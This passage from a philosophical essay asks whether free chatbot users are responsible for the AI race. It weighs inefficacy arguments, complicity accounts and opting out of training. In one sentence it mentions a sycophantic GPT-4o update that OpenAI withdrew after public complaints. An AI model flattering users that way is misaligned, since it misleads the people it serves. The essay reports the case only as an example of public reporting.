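The effect of one purchase depends on the day's total. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two even if one customer had stayed at home. If they buy exactly 50, any one of them could have spared 25 chickens by buying lentils. Customers don't usually know the total, but it should be a multiple of 25 about one day in 25, so the expected effect is still one chicken. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew the total would be 67 would have no reason of this kind to buy something else.

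A lab's purchases of computing power could work the same way. If it ordered another block of chips for every 10 million users it gained, one user would have a 1 in 10 million chance of triggering an order for 10 million people's worth of chips. On average, each user would be responsible for one person's worth of chips.

### Slack between the customer and the producer

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that Kagan's calculation works only if people know nothing about where the threshold is. His example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying one shirt leads to about one more being printed. But a customer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that this month's total won't land exactly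 on the threshold, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for pet food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based largely on the land and feed they can afford. He argues that someone who turns off the lights at home likewise reduces the load on the grid by too little for the power company to notice, so the company generates as much as before.

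In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman reply that slack doesn't tell a customer how close they are to a threshold. Kagan's butcher might keep five spare chickens and reorder when only those five are left. The spares move the threshold, but the number of sales between orders stays the same. The T-shirt customer is unusual because they know the seller's figures.

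In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) start from an estimate, based on large numbers of purchases, that farms produce about 0.76 more chickens for each additional one people buy. The figure is below one because higher demand raises the price, which deters some other buyers. If Americans bought a million more chickens in a week, farms would raise about 760,000 more. A shopper should expect their own purchase to have roughly that average effect, unless they have some reason to think it matters less than everyone else's.

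Isaacs and his co-authors agree with Budolfson about the T-shirts, and accept that some real purchases have a negligible effect. But they test another philosopher's invented example, a fast-food chain that hasn't changed its monthly order of a million chickens in ten years. They calculate that even there, buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches leads to more than 0.08 of a chicken.

Anyone who excuses themselves because a lab has enough slack to absorb the loss of one user may also have to give up on boycotts. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post about this debate, argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for a group not to bother. The same lab may be able to absorb the loss of a million users, as the QuitGPT campaign seems to have found.

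### Data, user counts and funding

Economists have estimated how chicken farms respond when demand changes, but nobody has measured how AI research responds when millions of free users leave. The effect probably depends on what those users were supplying.

The benefit of training data grows smoothly as more is added, so one user's data has an effect without crossing a threshold. That effect is tiny, and much smaller than an equal share of the total benefit, so Kagan's average would overstate it.

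Kagan also rejects the objection that an improvement too small to notice doesn't count. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which seems to raise the current by too little for the victim to feel. If no switch changed how the victim felt, the victim would feel the same with all thousand on as with none, which is false. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference. Similarly, nobody could notice a tiny fall in a model's error rate, but each answer is either right or wrong, so at least one answer must change. Philosopher Julia Nefsky disputes that all harms have sharp thresholds like this, though Kagan's argument applies more easily to chatbot mistakes than to pain.

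User milestones are thresholds, but one person has little effect on when a company reaches them. ChatGPT has been gaining about a million users a day, so one departure would delay its next milestone by less than a tenth of a second. Even if a funding round closed in that fraction of a second, investors putting in billions of dollars can presumably ask for exact figures, so they would have little reason to care which round number OpenAI had just announced.

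Budolfson's reply is more convincing for funding. OpenAI missed its user target and still raised money at much higher valuations, which suggests that its ability to raise money does not depend closely on its user count. Still, a valuation is a price, so it can fall slightly when demand falls.

It is also uncertain whether free users help the race at all, and if so, how much. A free user may cost a lab more than they bring in, which leaves it less money for research, whereas nobody thinks that buying chicken reduces the number of chickens that farms raise.

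The stakes could make even a tiny effect important. Suppose that losing 100 million free users would delay dangerous AI by one day, and that a day's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people by one in a million. Both effect sizes are invented. The departures would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so each user's leaving would be equivalent to a 1 in 12,500 chance of saving a life, which would be a good reason to give up a convenience.

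If the user thinks there is a 45% chance that leaving would have an equal and opposite effect, because the lab would save more on computing than it lost, the expected benefit falls by nine-tenths, to a 1 in 125,000 chance of saving a life. At 50%, the benefit disappears. The answer therefore depends as much on whether a person thinks free users help labs as on how dangerous they think AI is.

### Helping without making a difference

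Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it, contrary to what Kagan and Budolfson both assume. Many people vote because they think their vote helps their candidate get elected, though few expect it to decide the election, and Nefsky thinks they are right that it helps.

On this view, not every contribution counts as helping. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) gives the example of passengers who scoop water out of a sinking ship with buckets. If automatic pumps are certain to save the ship at the last moment, the scooping is superfluous, even if the passengers finish before the pumps start. Asker sets out two conditions for an act to be able to help. It must be possible for the outcome not to happen, at least partly because too few people act, and for it to happen,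 at least partly because enough do.

Leaving a chatbot can therefore help slow the race only if the labs might slow down partly because enough users left. Leaving would be pointless if a new law were certain to stop the race anyway, or if the labs were certain to carry on however many free users they lost. A slowdown prompted partly by users leaving seems more realistic at OpenAI, which plans to earn money from its free users, than at Anthropic, which depends on them much less.

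Nefsky describes the resulting duty as imperfect, a term from Kant. A person who worries about climate change should avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but no single trip has to be wrong. For chatbots, this would allow a worried user to ask some questions and skip others. This approach works well for training data and ads, which both depend on how much someone uses the product. But a single question puts a person in the weekly user count, so they would have to stop for whole weeks to reduce that contribution.

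Critics doubt that helping of this kind gives people much reason to act. Asker argues that the view fails two tests that Nefsky applies to rival views: a solution should provide a reason in all the cases that concern us, and that reason should be strong enough that a little convenience can't outweigh it. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping* also questions why people should help when their help makes no difference. These objections are serious for chatbot users, because convenience is often what they would give up by leaving. Nefsky's view makes it reasonable to see leaving as a step towards slowing the race, but someone deciding how much to sacrifice for that step still needs an estimate of its effect.

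### What counts as a sufficient reason

Read strictly, the third premise would implicate far too many people. Labs train on the public internet, so anyone who writes a blog or corrects a Wikipedia article also contributes to the race. So does anyone with a pension that holds shares in Microsoft or Nvidia. Few people think all these contributors need a special excuse.

The premise is more plausible if people who contribute less need less of a reason. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a hospital letter, do their job or study the dangers of AI has a good enough reason if the expected harm is as small and uncertain as the evidence suggests. Their reason is weaker if a model running on their own computer would do just as well, because they could get the same benefit without contributing to the frontier lab.

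Holding users responsible only if they contribute "knowingly" has an odd result. Someone who worries about AI does wrong by using a chatbot, while someone who has never thought about it does nothing wrong by using the same one. One way to avoid this is to hold people responsible for what they should have known. But it is hard to say that an ordinary user should have known that free use contributes to the race when people who have studied the labs' accounts aren't sure that it does.

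### Does asking a question mean joining in?

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person can share responsibility for a wrong even when their own part makes no difference. In his view, anyone who intends to do their part in a group's shared project is accountable for what the group does. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference. Kutz thinks each airman was still accountable for the destruction because each had joined in causing it.

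An engineer who trains frontier models clearly takes part in the lab's project in this sense. The shop developer from earlier sections doesn't seem to. She wants her shop to stop charging people twice, and she would want that even if the lab never built another model. She may know that the lab can learn from her session, but knowing that is different from trying to help it learn. Similarly, a person who buys a newspaper for the crossword helps pay for its political campaigns without joining them.

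Some users intend to help a lab improve its models. They include volunteers who test unreleased models, people who click the thumbs-up because they want the next version to be better, and people who move to Claude because they want Anthropic to win the AI race. On Kutz's account, these users share more responsibility than the shop developer, even if her long coding session is more useful to the lab than anything they do.

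Other philosophers would hold more people responsible. McMullen and Halteman attribute to Martin the view that people who buy meat are complicit because they belong to a group whose function is to signal demand, whatever effect each buyer has. ChatGPT's weekly users fit this description rather well, since OpenAI publishes their number and cites user growth as a reason to invest. But OpenAI made these users a group by counting them. They never agreed to signal anything, and many may not know they are part of a published total.

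Budolfson argues that claims of complicity, such as the claim that customers support a bad company by giving it money, run into the same problem as claims about consequences. If one purchase makes no expected difference to the company's revenue, it is hard to see how that customer supports it. Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, also holds that complicity can't explain why people should stop unless those people make a real contribution. The hardest case for anyone who disagrees with Budolfson and Nefsky is the heavy user who blocks ads and never pays, because that person adds one to the user count that signals demand but may well leave the lab poorer.

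### Lepora and Goodin's factors

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) give an account that depends less on what the user intends. They hold that a person is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and know about both the wrong and their contribution to it, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. A person who should have known how their actions contributed can also be complicit.

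On this account, a free user who believes the first two premises is complicit, but perhaps only slightly. Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for their contribution, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. The badness of the wrong is the same for everyone who contributes to the race, but the other factors vary a great deal:

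| | Free user who wants answers | Employee who persuades their firm to buy | Engineer who trains frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Chooses to use the product, but may not know what the lab gains | Chooses to recommend it and knows that the lab will gain a customer | Chooses the job and knows what it is for |
| Contribution | Tiny, and possibly negative | Small, but may decide a sale | Much larger, and sometimes includes planning |
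| Shared purpose | Usually none | Usually none | Usually a lot |

Lepora and Goodin assess a person's contribution to a wrong partly by its centrality. They consider all the ways the wrong could happen, weight each by its probability, and ask in what proportion the contribution would be essential.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance a lab pays for a dangerous model with money from business customers, a 30% chance it relies on investors who care only about business sales, and a 10% chance it depends on advertising to free users. A company that makes chips the lab can't do without is essential in all three cases, so its centrality is 1. Free users as a group have a centrality of 0.1. One free user is essential only if the advertising money would have fallen short without them, so their centrality is very close to zero.

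*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, lists other factors that affect the size of a contribution, such as how close it is to the wrong, whether it is reversible, and whether the person helped with the planning. A free user is far from the decision to train a dangerous model and has no part in planning it. Reversibility counts against them a little, because a lab can't easily remove a conversation from a model already trained on it.

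The blame Lepora and Goodin calculate is only *pro tanto*, meaning other considerations can outweigh it. An aid worker who pays a militia to let food through might be complicit in its crimes and still be right to pay. Likewise, a user can admit to being slightly complicit and still think that what they do with the chatbot justifies using it.

### Unpaid workers or willing contributors

How responsible a user is also depends on whether they contributed voluntarily. Some critics of technology companies think users are victims of the arrangement. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and co-authors including Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, criticizes companies for treating data as a by-product of people's lives that anyone can collect. It proposes treating data as work, which would mean paying the people who produce it.

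Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, made a related complaint on a mailing list for users of the text editor Emacs. Another member had compared using ChatGPT to editing Wikipedia, since both improve something that other people use. Stallman replied that people choose to edit Wikipedia, separately from reading it, and the result is free for everyone, whereas ChatGPT belongs to a company and learns from people who came for something else. He called this "being taken advantage of" rather than "collaborating".

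A heavy free user receives computing worth far more than their data would earn at the rates OpenAI offers developers, so it is hard to argue that labs underpay them. But those rates reflect what people will accept individually. Users could probably demand much more if they all bargained together, as workers do in a union, because a lab that can easily do without one person's conversations might struggle without everyone's.

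Even if labs exploit their users, the users may still share responsibility, just as underpaid workers in an arms factory may share some responsibility for the weapons they make. Stallman's stronger point is that users' contributions are neither voluntary nor active. If he is right, most users don't meet Lepora and Goodin's first condition for complicity, at least for training data.

The reply is that anyone who objects can opt out, so someone who could refuse in ten seconds and doesn't has apparently agreed. This argument is more convincing for some products than others. A ChatGPT user can refuse without losing anything, but a Gemini user has to give up their chat history, and a Meta user may find no clear way to refuse. Anthropic required existing users to choose, which is better evidence of consent than a setting most people never open.

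The small study of students described earlier suggests that some people who leave training on would turn it off if someone pointed out the setting. Leaving it on is therefore weak evidence of consent for users in general, but a worried user who has read about the setting and left it on has chosen to allow training.

Consent also has limits that an opt-out can't fix. A user who agrees to help improve a model can accept a risk to their own privacy, but not the risks of the AI race on behalf of everyone else, including people who have never used a chatbot.

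### What opting out changes

Opting out has very little effect on AI development. One person's data would barely change a model, and the lab keeps almost everything else the user supplies.

Opting out of training may make more difference to blame. If a contribution needs a reason in proportion to its size, even a trivial one needs some reason, and a ChatGPT user who leaves training on usually has none, since they would get the same answers with it off. A worried user can justify using a chatbot by what they get from it, but leaving training on is harder to justify unless they want to help. Any blame is still tiny, because the contribution is tiny.

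Opting out could also be a way to express dissent. Nefsky discusses vegetarians who won't eat leftover chicken that would otherwise be thrown away. Eating it would harm no animals, but refusing can express concern for animals and may help the vegetarians keep to their diet on other days. She argues that refusing makes sense only because they already have a reason to avoid meat in ordinary cases. If buying meat were harmless, a person who objected to factory farming could express that just as well by wearing a T-shirt.

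An opt-out is a poor way to express anything, because only the lab can see it, and even the lab can't tell whether someone is worried about the AI race or about their medical history. Someone who wants to protest would do better to say publicly why they object. Giving up chatbots could make that protest more convincing, since people tend to take campaigners who make sacrifices more seriously.

### The case for sharing data

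Some people who fear advanced AI may want to share their data, because labs can use it to make models safer. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a thumbs-down with an explanation could help the lab fix the problem. Without such reports, the lab might not learn of it until someone was hurt. On this view, a user who finds a harmful answer has a reason to share that conversation even if they normally opt out.

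The objection is that the same report makes the product better. A chatbot that gives correct doses is safer, but it is also more useful to hospitals, and the lab can spend what hospitals pay on training a more powerful model. A user who clicks the thumbs-down on ChatGPT or Claude also can't limit the lab to the part of the conversation about the medicine, and the rest may include ordinary questions and corrections unrelated to safety.

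Sharing a single conversation still seems right when it shows a serious safety problem. Doing so could keep another patient from harm, and it adds as little to the AI race as sharing any other conversation. This is a much weaker argument for leaving training on all year, because most conversations contain no safety problem.

A user can also report a problem without giving the lab a conversation to train on. For example, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update after people complained publicly. A public report lets journalists, regulators and other labs see the problem. The report can still help the company improve its product, and any lab can train on what people post online, but a short description of a mistake gives a lab less to train on than a long conversation.

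Others might share their data with a lab they consider safer than its rivals. The same objection applies, because the data would also make that lab's models more capable. Sharing it therefore makes sense only for someone who cares more about which lab leads than about the pace of the race. The data would probably matter very little, but the decision to share it could matter more to how much blame the user deserves. A person who leaves training on because they never noticed the setting hasn't joined anyone's project, but on Kutz's account, someone who leaves it on to help Anthropic win has joined the company's project and is accountable for what it does if it succeeds.
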